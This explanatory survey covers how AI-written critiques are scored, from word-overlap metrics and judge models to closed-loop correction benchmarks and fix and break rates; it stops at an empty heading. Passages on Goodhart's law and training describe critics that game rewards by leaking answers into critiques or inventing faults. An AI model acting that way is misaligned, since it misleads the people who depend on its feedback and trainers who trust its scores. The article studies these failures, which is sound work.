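# Judging AI feedback by what it fixes rather than how it reads

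## Critiques, revisions and the ways of scoring them

A critique is written feedback that describes what is wrong with a piece of work and often suggests how to fix it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now critique their own answers, one another's answers and people's work. A critique is meant to improve something else, such as an answer, a program, a model in training or a person's judgement. An evaluator can therefore compare critics, the models or people that write critiques, by scoring either the text of their critiques or what happens after someone uses them. The two scores do not always favour the same critic, and when they differ, the choice of score determines which critic people end up relying on.

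### From draft to check

The full chain has four steps. A model or person writes a draft. A critic writes a critique of it. A reviser, again a model or a person, changes the draft after reading the critique. A ground-truth check, such as an answer key or a program's test suite, then shows whether the revised work is right.

One example task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The draft answer is 53, the sum of 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. The critic points out that this counts the multiples of 15 twice. There are six of those, so the reviser subtracts six and gets 47, which matches the answer key.

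In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to draft, critique and revise answers, mainly summaries. The models produce an answer A from a question Q, a critique C from (Q, A), and a revised answer from (Q, A, C). In one sample, the question asks for the setting of a story. The draft describes a medieval kingdom, the critique is that the setting is a video game, and the revision places the kingdom in Minecraft. The researchers also trained the models to revise from (Q, A) alone, which shows how well they can revise without a critique. Any claim that a critique helped depends on knowing this.

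### Why oversight depends on critiques

Supervising AI has become partly a problem of volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's share above 80% in May 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint there.

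The other problem is that a proof or program may be too difficult for the person or weaker model approving it to judge. Researchers call the search for ways to supervise such work scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does.

Critiques help with both problems if judging the critique is easier than judging the work, an assumption that Saunders and colleagues state. It clearly holds in the counting example, where a reader who would have missed the double count can confirm it in seconds by looking at the number 15. The assumption is less secure where critics report problems that do not exist. The background section of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) traces this failing through earlier experiments.

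The critic need not be able to do the work itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model criticise a larger one's work on 60 competition mathematics problems. Alone, the small model solved 40% of them and the larger one 71.7%. After reading the small model's critiques, the larger one solved 75%. That is 45 problems instead of 43, which is thin evidence. On an instruction-following test with a different pair of models, the rise was much larger, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

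Models in training need far more feedback, and much of it comes from a reward model, which scores outputs. A training procedure uses these scores to adjust another model, called the policy. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which return only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique comparing two answers and then name the better one. A generative reward model is thus a critic whose judgements directly shape the policy.

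### Four ways to score a critique

One method compares the critique with a reference critique that people have written or approved, counting either shared words or shared points. The references are expensive. Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples. A second method has a judge, human or model, read the critique and rate it. This works without a reference, but the judge must know enough to tell a true objection from one that merely sounds plausible. Both methods yield text scores.

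A third method scores only the critic's verdict on whether the work is right or wrong. An answer key for the draft is enough to do this.

The fourth way is to give the critique to a reviser and check the result, which produces an outcome score. This requires a ground-truth check that works on the revised version and an extra run of the reviser for every critique. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built this way for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In code review, the equivalent is to run the program's tests or count the comments that developers act on.

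Three hypothetical critiques of the draft answer 53 show how far the methods can diverge. Suppose the reference critique reads "The draft counts multiples of 15 twice" and the reviser follows any advice it gets.

| Critique | Resemblance to the reference | Careful judge | Verdict | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You counted multiples of 15 twice. Subtract them." | High | High | Right | 47, right |
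| "You counted multiples of 3 wrongly. There are 34." | Middling, from shared words | Low, since the claim is false | Right | 54, wrong |
| "This is wrong. Try again." | Low | Low | Right | 47 from a strong reviser, perhaps 53 again from a weak one |

All three verdicts are right, so the verdict method cannot separate the critiques. In practice, too, a model can choose correctly and still give a poor critique. Li and colleagues dropped the reward for critique content in one version of their reward model. In 25.8% of that model's correct choices, the critique overlapped by half or less with the core arguments of the human one. With the reward restored, the figure was 17.1%.

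The last row of the table shows a weakness of outcome scores. The same five-word critique gets full marks with one reviser and possibly none with another, so the score depends on both the critic and the reviser.

The evidence on how often the methods disagree on real critics is mixed. Li and colleagues' method beat the baselines on all four of their measures: agreement with human critiques, the correctness of the critic's choices, the gains of two separate revisers, and the quality of a policy trained on the critic's scores. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the measures disagreed. On 4,181 olympiad-level problems, they compared a pipeline, in which a dedicated reviewer sends advice to a separate solver, with an open discussion among three peers who share one candidate answer. When the pipeline's reviewer raised an alarm, it pointed to a real error 86%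 of the time, against 64% in the discussion. Yet its useful critiques changed the next answer in only 34% of cases, against 94%, and the rate of repairs guided by the reviewer was 0.051, against 0.286. The experiment shows that a system whose alarms are more often right can still repair fewer errors. It does not show what caused the gap, because the two designs differ in more than how advice is delivered.

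### Fix rate, break rate and uplift

Accuracy after revision mixes two opposite movements. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that become right after revision, and the break rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Uplift is the result with the critique minus the result of revising without it, under the same budget. Take 100 drafts, of which 50 are wrong:

| | Revision with the critique | Second attempt without a critique |
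|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts fixed | 20 of 50 (fix rate 40%) | 12 of 50 (fix rate 24%) |
| Right drafts broken | 5 of 50 (break rate 10%) | 4 of 50 (break rate 8%) |
| Right answers at the end | 65 | 58 |

The raw gain is 15 points, from 50 to 65. But the reviser would have gained 8 of those by trying again on its own, so the uplift is 7.

The same rates can give very different gains. If a share *a* of the drafts is right, the fix rate is *f* and the break rate is *b*, then the accuracy after revision is

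*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

and revision pays only where (1 − *a*)*f* exceeds *ab*. With the critic above, the balance tips at 80%. Give it 100 drafts of which 90 are right, and it fixes 4, breaks 9 and leaves 85. A fix rate without a break rate and a starting accuracy therefore tells a developer little.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reports a case of such a loss. The experiment used examples of an agent's failures to revise its playbook, the written instructions that it follows. The revisions fixed 28% of the 37 questions that the agent had got wrong but broke 31% of the 143 that it had got right, for an average loss of 19 points. More than half of the broken answers failed on form, because they ran into the length limit, came in another format or lacked an answer line. Revisions made without evidence about failures lost 35.4 points. The feedback therefore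 had a positive uplift of about 16 points over that baseline even though its raw gain was negative, but the comparison used few revisions. Leaving the playbook unchanged gave a better score than either kind of revision.

Papers use different names for these rates and count different things. The break rate in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) is the share of grading criteria that a research report already covered, at least in part, whose scores drop after revision. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) pairs "successful corrections" with "false reversals", where mistaken criticism leads an agent to spoil something that worked. Neither figure is enough alone, since an agent that ignored all feedback would never make a false reversal.

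Uplift is hard to measure because the comparison must be made "under the same budget". In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model with a single attempt solved 56.8% of the problems, a model that could retry after a failed submission solved 78.8%, and the pipeline with a reviewer solved 85.2%. Retrying alone accounts for 22 points of the 28-point gain. The remaining 6 points overstate the reviewer's contribution, because the pipeline used about eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the model that retried without a reviewer.

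*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matches the number of attempts instead, comparing a model that gets feedback after each failure with one that makes independent attempts. On one set of reasoning tasks, independent attempts solved at most about 14%, while the best model with feedback solved 50% in five attempts. The design favours feedback because whoever supplies it may know the correct answer or the grading criteria, and because each run stops at the first success, so no later revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

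### Validity and Goodhart's law

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to tests of language models. Two forms of validity matter most for critiques. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the first, criterion validity, as correlation with an external standard, such as performance in real use. A text score has criterion validity if critiques with high scores lead to better revisions, which only an experiment can establish. The second, content validity, is coverage of everything important in the thing measured, and outcome scores can fall short of it. An answer key for the counting problem checks only the final number, so a critique that fixed a faulty step in a solution that already reached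 the correct answer, 47, would get no credit. Validity also depends on what a score is used for. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) accept false alarms from the checks that train OpenAI's coding models but want few from the reviewer that comments on people's code, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what it did once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart put the idea forward in 1975 in a discussion of British monetary policy, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) extends it to AI metrics. Training makes a score a target because it pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator may learn to produce overly cautious or stylised output that raises its reward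 but annoys users. Scores based on verdicts are especially easy to game, because a critic that chooses between two answers is right half the time by luck. Li and colleagues point out that training then reinforces the unreliable critique along with the lucky choice. Outcome scores can also be gamed, because a critic rewarded for corrected answers can write the answer into the critique for the reviser to copy.

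### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Language technology researchers faced this choice long before chatbots. Galliers and Spärck Jones (1993), in *Evaluating natural language processing systems*, set out a general framework for such tests. The field came to divide them into intrinsic evaluation, which examines a system's output itself, and extrinsic evaluation, which examines the system's effect on something outside it. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil platform. An intrinsic evaluation would check whether the reports are correct and readable, while an extrinsic one would check whether they support good decisions on the platform. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe the extrinsic test of a component as running the whole application with and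 without it, which is close to uplift.

Whether an evaluation is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on what counts as the system. *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation* (Spärck Jones, 1994) gives the example of a program that teaches house design to architecture students. It treats the program and students as one setup whose purpose is learning, so how fast the students learn is an intrinsic measure. By the same reasoning, scoring the corrected answer is extrinsic evaluation for a critic alone but intrinsic evaluation for a critic and reviser sold as one product.

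Intrinsic tests made up about 75% of the evaluations of published text-generation systems in a 2015 count cited by *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). *That's Nice . . .What Can You Do With It?* (Belz, 2009) had already collected cases where such tests were misleading. In one, doctors rated graphs of medical data above written descriptions but made better diagnoses from the descriptions. In another, a comparison of 15 text-generation systems, eight intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but none had a significant positive correlation with any of three measures of how well people performed a task using the output. None of this work concerned critiques, so it shows that intrinsic and task-based scores can disagree, but not how often they do for AI feedback.

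Belz also objected that researchers validated automatic measures against human ratings without ever testing the ratings themselves, so no result could show that the ratings were wrong. Researchers usually defended this by saying that extrinsic tests cost too much. Belz proposed running such a test once, on the measure itself, rather than for every new system. Researchers would then know how closely the automatic score tracks performance in use, and could rely on it to that extent.

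## Scoring the text of a critique

Text scores range from word counts to grades from a model that reads the critique. The more sophisticated scores capture more of the critique's meaning, but they depend more on the model's judgment, which may be wrong.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, the best-known word count, comes from machine translation, where Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, a program computes the precision *p*ₙ, the share of the critique's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram that the critique repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

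BLEU = BP × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)

The brevity penalty (BP) is 1 if the critique is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *c* is the number of words in the critique and *r* is the number in the reference. Without the penalty, a critic could score well by writing only a few words that are likely to appear in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

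ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has *L* words, the candidate text has *c* words, and the reference text has *r* words, then precision is *L*/*c*, recall is *L*/*r*, and their harmonic mean is 2*L*/(*c* + *r*).

In the counting problem, where the draft answer was 53, the reference critique reads "The draft counts multiples of 15 twice". Here is how a true critique and a false one compare with it, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

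| | "You counted multiples of 15 twice. Subtract them." (true) | "The draft counts multiples of 3 twice." (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 4 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| Runs of two | 3 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| BLEU | 34.6 | 64.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 53.3 | 85.7 |

The false critique wins on both measures because it copies the reference and changes only the number that matters.

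A related measure, chrF, compares runs of up to six characters, so "counts" and "counted" match in part. Embedding similarity goes further. A language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors **v** and **w**:

cos(**v**, **w**) = (**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖)

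The cosine similarity of two texts' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two texts can share no words and still score well.

### The same fault in different words

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how badly these measures can miss a match. The code comes from python-telegram-bot, a library for building bots on the messaging service Telegram. One function checks that a keyboard is a list of rows, each a list of buttons. A new line in it reads the first item of the first row before the function has checked that the rows are lists. A human reviewer objected that a list containing only the number 1 would therefore raise an exception. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also objected that the line reads the item too early, and gave the same input and two kinds of empty list as examples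 that could cause errors.

Both comments describe the same fault, and Codex's covers more cases of it. With the human comment as the reference, Codex's gets these scores out of 100:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (BLEU with runs of up to four words) | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 7.02 |
| chrF | 20.74 |
| Embedding similarity | 54.59 |

Codex's comment has a BLEU score of zero against the human's because the two share no run of four words. BLEU multiplies its precisions for runs of different lengths, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Yet when a coding agent revised the program from Codex's comment, the revised program passed a test for the fault the human had described.

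The embedding score is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues regard 54.59 as too moderate to show that the comments agree. But *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similarities of 0.51 and 0.64 for two pairs of comments that people judged equivalent, and 0.22 for an unrelated pair. On that scale, 54.59 would look like a match. Embedding models differ in how they spread their scores, so a score means little without the same model's scores for known matches and mismatches.

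Jiang and colleagues also found the opposite error. A reviewer had written "swallow?", asking whether the code was silently ignoring an error it had caught. An automated tool produced "stringbuilder?", a programming component for assembling text. People gave this the lowest of five grades, yet its BLEU score was 70.71. The two comments share only the question mark. Comments this short contain no runs of three or four words, so a program needs a rule for scoring the missing runs. One common rule adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for runs of two words or more, and it reproduces the published figure: ⁴√(1/2 × 1/2 × 1 × 1) = 0.7071.

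Such cases are not rare. Jiang and colleagues took 5,164 comments written by four tools from 2022 and 2023, and three people graded each from 1 (unrelated to the reference) to 5 (identical). They then compared each measure's scores with the human grades using rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. BLEU reached 0.22, ROUGE 0.25 and the best embedding model 0.38. Two language models that read both comments and graded the match reached 0.47 and 0.49. Half of the comments that people called essentially equivalent to the reference had a BLEU score of 8.62 or less.

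ChatGPT gave exactly the human grade 80% of the time, but a program that always answered 1 would have done so more often, because 91% of the comments were unrelated to their references. Rank correlation is therefore the better guide to how well the language models grade. The human grades are also limited, because the graders compared each comment with the reference and did not assess the code. Even a careful grader would have given the lowest grade to a tool that found a real bug the reference reviewer had missed.

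*CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of that problem. A human reviewer asked whether a function call in a code change would slow the program down. A model instead generated a question about why the code tested for an all-zero identifier, which seemed an odd condition. Both are reasonable comments on the change, but the model's BLEU score was 0.0458 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric that matched meaning better would not help, because the two comments mean different things.

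### Comparing claims

The methods in this group break a critique into points and check each one. MetaCritique, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *The Critique of Critique*, uses the language model GPT-4 at every step:

1. It writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the draft.
2. It splits both critiques into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense alone.
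3. It checks each claim in the critique under test. The share that is true is the precision.
4. It checks whether the critique under test states or implies each claim in the reference. The share covered is the recall.

The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the counting problem, the true critique claims that the draft counts multiples of 15 twice and that the fix is to subtract them. Both claims are true, and together they cover the reference, so precision and recall are both 1. The critique that blames multiples of 3 scores zero on both. BLEU ranked the two critiques in the opposite order.

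Sun and colleagues tested the method on 300 critiques of 100 flawed answers to questions in reasoning, summarisation and two other kinds of task. On critiques written by models, the method's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human scores, against 0.38 when GPT-4 gave each critique a single grade. The comparison favours MetaCritique because the human scores came from people who labelled the same claims as GPT-4, using references GPT-4 had written, and then applied the same formula. The result shows that GPT-4 can stand in for people in checking claims, but it is much weaker evidence that F1 identifies the more useful critique.

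F1 also gives every claim equal weight, so a remark about style counts as much as an error that ruins the answer. This puts brief critics at a disadvantage. Human critiques averaged 3.3 claims, and model critiques 8.1. Humans had the highest precision of the five critics that Sun and colleagues ranked, 83%, but their F1 of 64 was below GPT-3.5's 69 because they covered less of the reference. If the points they omitted were minor, the shorter list might have helped a reviser more.

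Some direct evidence links the score to the quality of revisions. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, using a different critique each time, and then had people and GPT-4 choose the better revision. The critique with the higher F1 tended to produce the preferred revision, though the revisions were not checked against an answer key. Sun and colleagues also warn that recall works poorly for creative tasks, where many different suggestions may be equally good.

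CRScore scores a code review without a human reference. For each code change, a 6.7-billion-parameter model lists statements about what the change does and implies, and conventional code-analysis tools add the faults they detect. An embedding model then compares every sentence of the review with every item on the list. A pair counts as a match if its similarity exceeds 0.7314, a threshold Naik and colleagues set from the scores of one model's reviews. "Conciseness" is the share of the review's sentences that match at least one item, and "comprehensiveness" is the share of items that match at least one sentence. The overall score, "relevance", is the harmonic mean of the two.

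People judged 82.6% of the model's statements correct, so the list is fairly reliable. Relevance had a rank correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of the reviews, though the raters worked from a corrected version of the same list. BLEU's ranking of nine systems had a correlation of −0.3 with the human ranking, which is no better than chance with so few systems.

CRScore measures whether a review is on topic, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Many items on the list only describe the change, so a review that summarises the code accurately and criticises nothing can score well. A sentence that describes a fault backwards may also be rated as similar to the correct statement, since the two use nearly the same words.

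### Judges that read the critique

A judge model can in principle weigh all of this at once. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, had GPT-4 grade critiques from 1 to 10 on nine kinds of task, with a reference critique beside each one as an example of an 8. GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 0.66 with human grades with the reference and 0.47 without it, compared with 0.79 for the average human grader.

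In one case, a user asked for a recipe for Koldskål, a sweet Danish dish made with buttermilk, and the draft answer listed onions, carrots, cabbage and other vegetables. The critique said only that the recipe was not provided. GPT-4 gave this critique an 8 without a reference and a 2 with a reference that explained the dish and listed four separate problems. Lan and colleagues take the 2 to be the correct grade. It probably is for someone reading the critique, but a model that can already produce a correct Koldskål recipe might need only that one sentence to fix the draft.

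References can also bias the grades. In this benchmark, GPT-4 drafted the references, which people then revised, and it also judged the critiques. It gave its own critiques an average of 7.84 and those of human annotators 5.61. Yet the annotators were slightly better at rating the quality of the drafts. They overlooked more errors than GPT-4 did, but false alarms made up a smaller share of their faults (11% against 16%). GPT-4's lead may come partly from thoroughness and partly from its resemblance to references in its own style, and we can't tell from the grades how much each contributed.

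The judge's instructions also matter. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, a human reviewer wanted to replace a database field limited to 200 characters with one that had no such limit. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, noticed the limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it. A judge model correctly decided that the two comments raised the same concern, but Claude Code's advice would have left a limit in place. A judge told to assess the remedy too might have caught the difference.

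### Do better grades bring better corrections?

Lan and colleagues are unusual in having tested this. They gave two models, InternLM2-20B and Llama2-70B, feedback from three sources and had them correct wrong answers. On the mathematics and programming tasks, the results were:

| Source of feedback | Grade of feedback | Corrected by InternLM2-20B | Corrected by Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2.24 | 7.15% | 5.33% |
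| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Reference | 8.00 | 50.50% | 42.34% |

Critiques with higher scores consistently lead to better corrections, according to the paper. The table shows this order for both revisers, but the gains are oddly uneven. GPT-4 graded the critiques from 1 to 10, and the other columns give the percentage of revised answers that passed an answer key or test suite. With InternLM2-20B as reviser, the pass rate rises by only three percentage points as the grade rises by more than five points, then by forty over the next half point.

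A copying error probably explains part of this. The paper's detailed results give InternLM2-20B's feedback an average of 5.01 on these tasks, and 7.53 is GPT-4's average. With the 5.01 figure, the two increases in grade are about equal, at roughly 2.8 and 3 points, but one still comes with three more corrections per hundred and the other with forty.

The reference feedback's grade of 8.00 is not a measurement, because the benchmark fixes every reference at 8. More importantly, GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted this feedback. Annotators were told to remove direct mentions of the answers, but a critic who knows the right result can still point to exactly the right step. The jump to 50% may therefore reflect the advantage of knowing the answers, and it is weak evidence that feedback graded 8 is worth that much more than feedback graded 5.

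The remaining step, between the two models' feedback, amounts to about half a dozen problems for InternLM2-20B. It is unclear whether this feedback helped at all. Averaged over all the models tested, revisers corrected 14.4% of the answers with no feedback, 13.0% with their own and 43.7% with the reference. For Llama2-70B with reference feedback, the table gives 42.34%, but a breakdown by task in the same paper averages 6.67%. If the breakdown is right, this reviser did worse with the reference than with InternLM2-20B's feedback, and the order no longer holds.

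The order was the same for chat, translation and other language tasks, but there GPT-4 graded both the feedback and the corrections, so the test compares one text score with another. Overall, the experiment gives good reason to think that feedback informed by the right answer helps a great deal. But it included only three sources of feedback, so it cannot show that a critic with a somewhat higher grade will lead to more corrections than a lower-graded one.

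### Why text scores persist

New code review benchmarks are moving away from word overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' list, all three benchmarks from 2021 and 2022 relied on it. Of the three from 2025, ContextCRBench and SWE-CARE still did, though SWE-CARE added a judge model and a check on whether comments point to the right place in the code. CRScore's benchmark used embeddings instead. None of the five from 2026 uses word overlap. Qodo's benchmark and CR-Bench rely on judge models, AACR-Bench checks only the location of comments, and the other two measure what happens after the review. Other work still compares critiques with human ones, but in a more refined way, as in the reward model by Li and colleagues.

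Scoring text is still worthwhile, partly because it is fast and inexpensive. BLEU takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, and even a judge model needs only one reading. Lan and colleagues estimated that writing their references from scratch would have cost nearly $29,000, so they used GPT-4 to draft them. But once a benchmark has references, developers can reuse them for any number of critics. Text scores also work for essays, advice and other tasks without an answer key. And developers can use precision and recall to see whether a critic invents faults or overlooks them, which a count of corrected answers does not show.

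The best argument for scoring a critique's text is that a true criticism stays true even when the reviser cannot act on it. Lan and colleagues gave many models the same reference feedback on mathematics and programming answers. GPT-4 corrected 70% of the answers with it, while Yi-6B, a much smaller model, corrected 9.5%.

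## Scoring a critique by the corrected answer

The verdict is the easiest part of a critique to check, because all you need is an answer key for the draft. Checking the corrected answer takes more work, but it also tests the rest of the critique.

### Matching the verdict

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, tested the verdicts of 17 language models on about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and other fields. The score measures how well a critic picks out the wrong answers. Suppose it rejects *m* answers, *n* answers are actually wrong, and *k* answers belong to both groups. Then

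precision *P* = *k*/*m*

recall *R* = *k*/*n*

F1 = 2*k*/(*m* + *n*), again the harmonic mean of the two

In this collection, 51.63% of the answers were wrong, so a critic that tosses a coin has a precision of 51.63% and a recall of 50%. The paper uses the resulting F1 of 50.8 as its baseline. This baseline is low, since a critic that rejects every answer has the same precision and perfect recall, for an F1 of about 68. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat that score, and GPT-3.5 did so with just one of three prompts. GPT-4's best score was 86.

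Lin and colleagues also had the models correct the answers, and the two scores sometimes ranked models differently. With worked examples in the prompt, the chat version of LLaMa-2-70b had a higher F1 than the instruction-tuned Mixtral-8×7b, 59.9 against 53.7. But only 44.8% of the answers were right after LLaMa corrected them, down from 48.4% before, while 51.3% were right after Mixtral's corrections. Mixtral was also better at answering the questions directly, so its lead in correction may owe little to its critiques.

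### Right verdicts, poor critiques

In January 2025 Tang and colleagues, who built the RealCritic benchmark, reported a human study of what verdict matching lets through. The critic's verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, 30.1% of the critiques were poor, and 26.0% were poor but came with a right verdict. These percentages fit a sample of 123 critiques:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
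| Acceptable critique | 68 | 18 |
| Poor critique | 32 | 5 |

Verdict matching would accept the 100 critiques in the first column, about a third of which are poor. It would also accept 32 of the 37 poor critiques, or 86%. That 86% depends on a generous definition, because the study called a critique with a wrong verdict poor only if it contradicted itself. If all 23 critiques with wrong verdicts count as poor, verdict matching accepts 32 of 55, or 58%. The share of accepted critiques that are poor is about a third under either definition, so that figure is safer to quote.

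A critique can be poor in this way without saying anything strange. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe critiques that approve every step of a solution and then reject the final answer. In the counting problem, such a critique would accept the 33 multiples of 3, the 20 multiples of 5 and their sum, and then call 53 wrong. The verdict is right, but it doesn't tell a reviser that the multiples of 15 were counted twice.

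Newer models have the same problem. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models judge 888 proofs in which experts had marked the errors. They scored the verdicts alone, then again with the requirement that the explanation agree with the experts' analysis. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when the explanation also had to be sound. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with an inadequate explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, 37.9%, but its explanations for those rejections were nearly always sound, so its score under the stricter test was 35.0%.

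Verdict scores can also miss real improvement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and rewarded it for coming close to the experts' grade. The model could earn the full reward for grading a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the faults it reported. The researchers added a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the grade. The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while grading accuracy did not change. The same kind of checker supplied both the quality scores and part of the training reward, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

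A sound critique may not change the answer. When Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison of a reviewer pipeline with an open discussion, the pipeline was again more often right when it raised an alarm. But its useful critiques changed the next answer in only 9% of cases, compared with 74% in the discussion.

### RealCritic's closed loop

RealCritic scores the correction. Tang and colleagues call earlier benchmarks open-loop, because the evaluation ends with the critique. In their closed loop, a model receives a question and a draft solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. For *N* items, with *r*ᵢ the final answer of the correction and *a*ᵢ the answer in the key, the score is

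(1/*N*) × Σ 1[*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The critique's wording does not add to the score by itself.

The benchmark has 2,093 items from eight tasks. The five math tasks are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The three science tasks are ARC-Challenge (school level), GPQA (graduate level) and the science part of MMLU. About half of the drafts are correct.

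Models can work in three modes. In cross-critique, they receive prepared drafts, so every model faces the same errors. In self-critique, they work on their own solutions. In the iterative mode, they repeat critique and correction over several rounds.

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, led in all three modes. The conventional models of the time sometimes did worse after self-critique or several rounds than when they simply answered the question. Two of the average results in cross-critique, beside each model's accuracy when it answers without a draft, are:

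| Model | Direct answer | After cross-critique | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% | −3.5 points |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% | +6.3 points |

The two models are almost equally accurate when they solve problems directly, but their closed-loop scores differ by ten points, so the benchmark measures something that direct accuracy does not. It is less clear whether the gap reflects the quality of the critiques.

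### What critics fix and what they break

For self-critique, the paper reports corrections as a share of all items, which understates how often the model fixes a wrong answer. On ARC, o1-mini corrected 68 of its 263 answers, or 25.85%. Only 84 had been wrong, so its fix rate was 81%. It also changed 17 of the 179 right answers to wrong ones, a break rate of 9.5%. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 87.5%.

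Estimates for cross-critique come from a second run. In their work on self-evolving critics, Tang, Li and colleagues tested three critics on RealCritic's tasks, once with only wrong drafts and once with a balanced set. On the first set, accuracy after correction is simply the fix rate. If the wrong drafts in the balanced set are equally hard to fix, the break rate follows from the formula for accuracy after revision:

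| Critic | Accuracy, all drafts wrong (fix rate) | Accuracy, half the drafts wrong | Implied break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 57.7% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after training on critiques | 50.0% | 62.1% | 26% |
| o1-mini | 51.6% | 65.7% | 20% |

Training raised the fix rate for wrong solutions by ten points but left the break rate for correct ones about the same. A benchmark made only of wrong drafts would have shown the improvement but not the correct solutions that the model still broke.

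Correction also lowered accuracy on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On GPQA, about 50% of the draft answers were right before correction. After correction, 31.1% were right with Qwen2.5-72B and 45.3% with o1-mini.

### Separating the critic from the solver

The same model writes both the critique and the correction in RealCritic, so a low score can mean that the model missed the error or that it found the error but couldn't fix it. A high score can mean that the model solved the problem from scratch and made little use of its own critique.

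One partial remedy is to require the critic to identify the first wrong step as well as correct the answer, as Tang, Li and colleagues did for wrong solutions in a second test. This denies credit to critics that reach the right answer without finding the mistake, but people must first label the steps.

Another approach holds the feedback constant to see how much the reviser matters. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks with rules that a program can check, such as writing an exact number of words while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

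Starting from the same drafts on the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 76.2% of the time and GLM-4 9B 12.9%, so better first drafts did not cause the gap. The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the choice of reviser matters less among the strongest models, at least when the feedback specifies exactly what to change, as critiques of reasoning rarely do.

If the same reviser works from every critic's output, differences in revising skill do not affect the ranking. RealCritic does not use a single reviser, so the fairest available comparison is with what each model achieves alone.

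### Which baseline?

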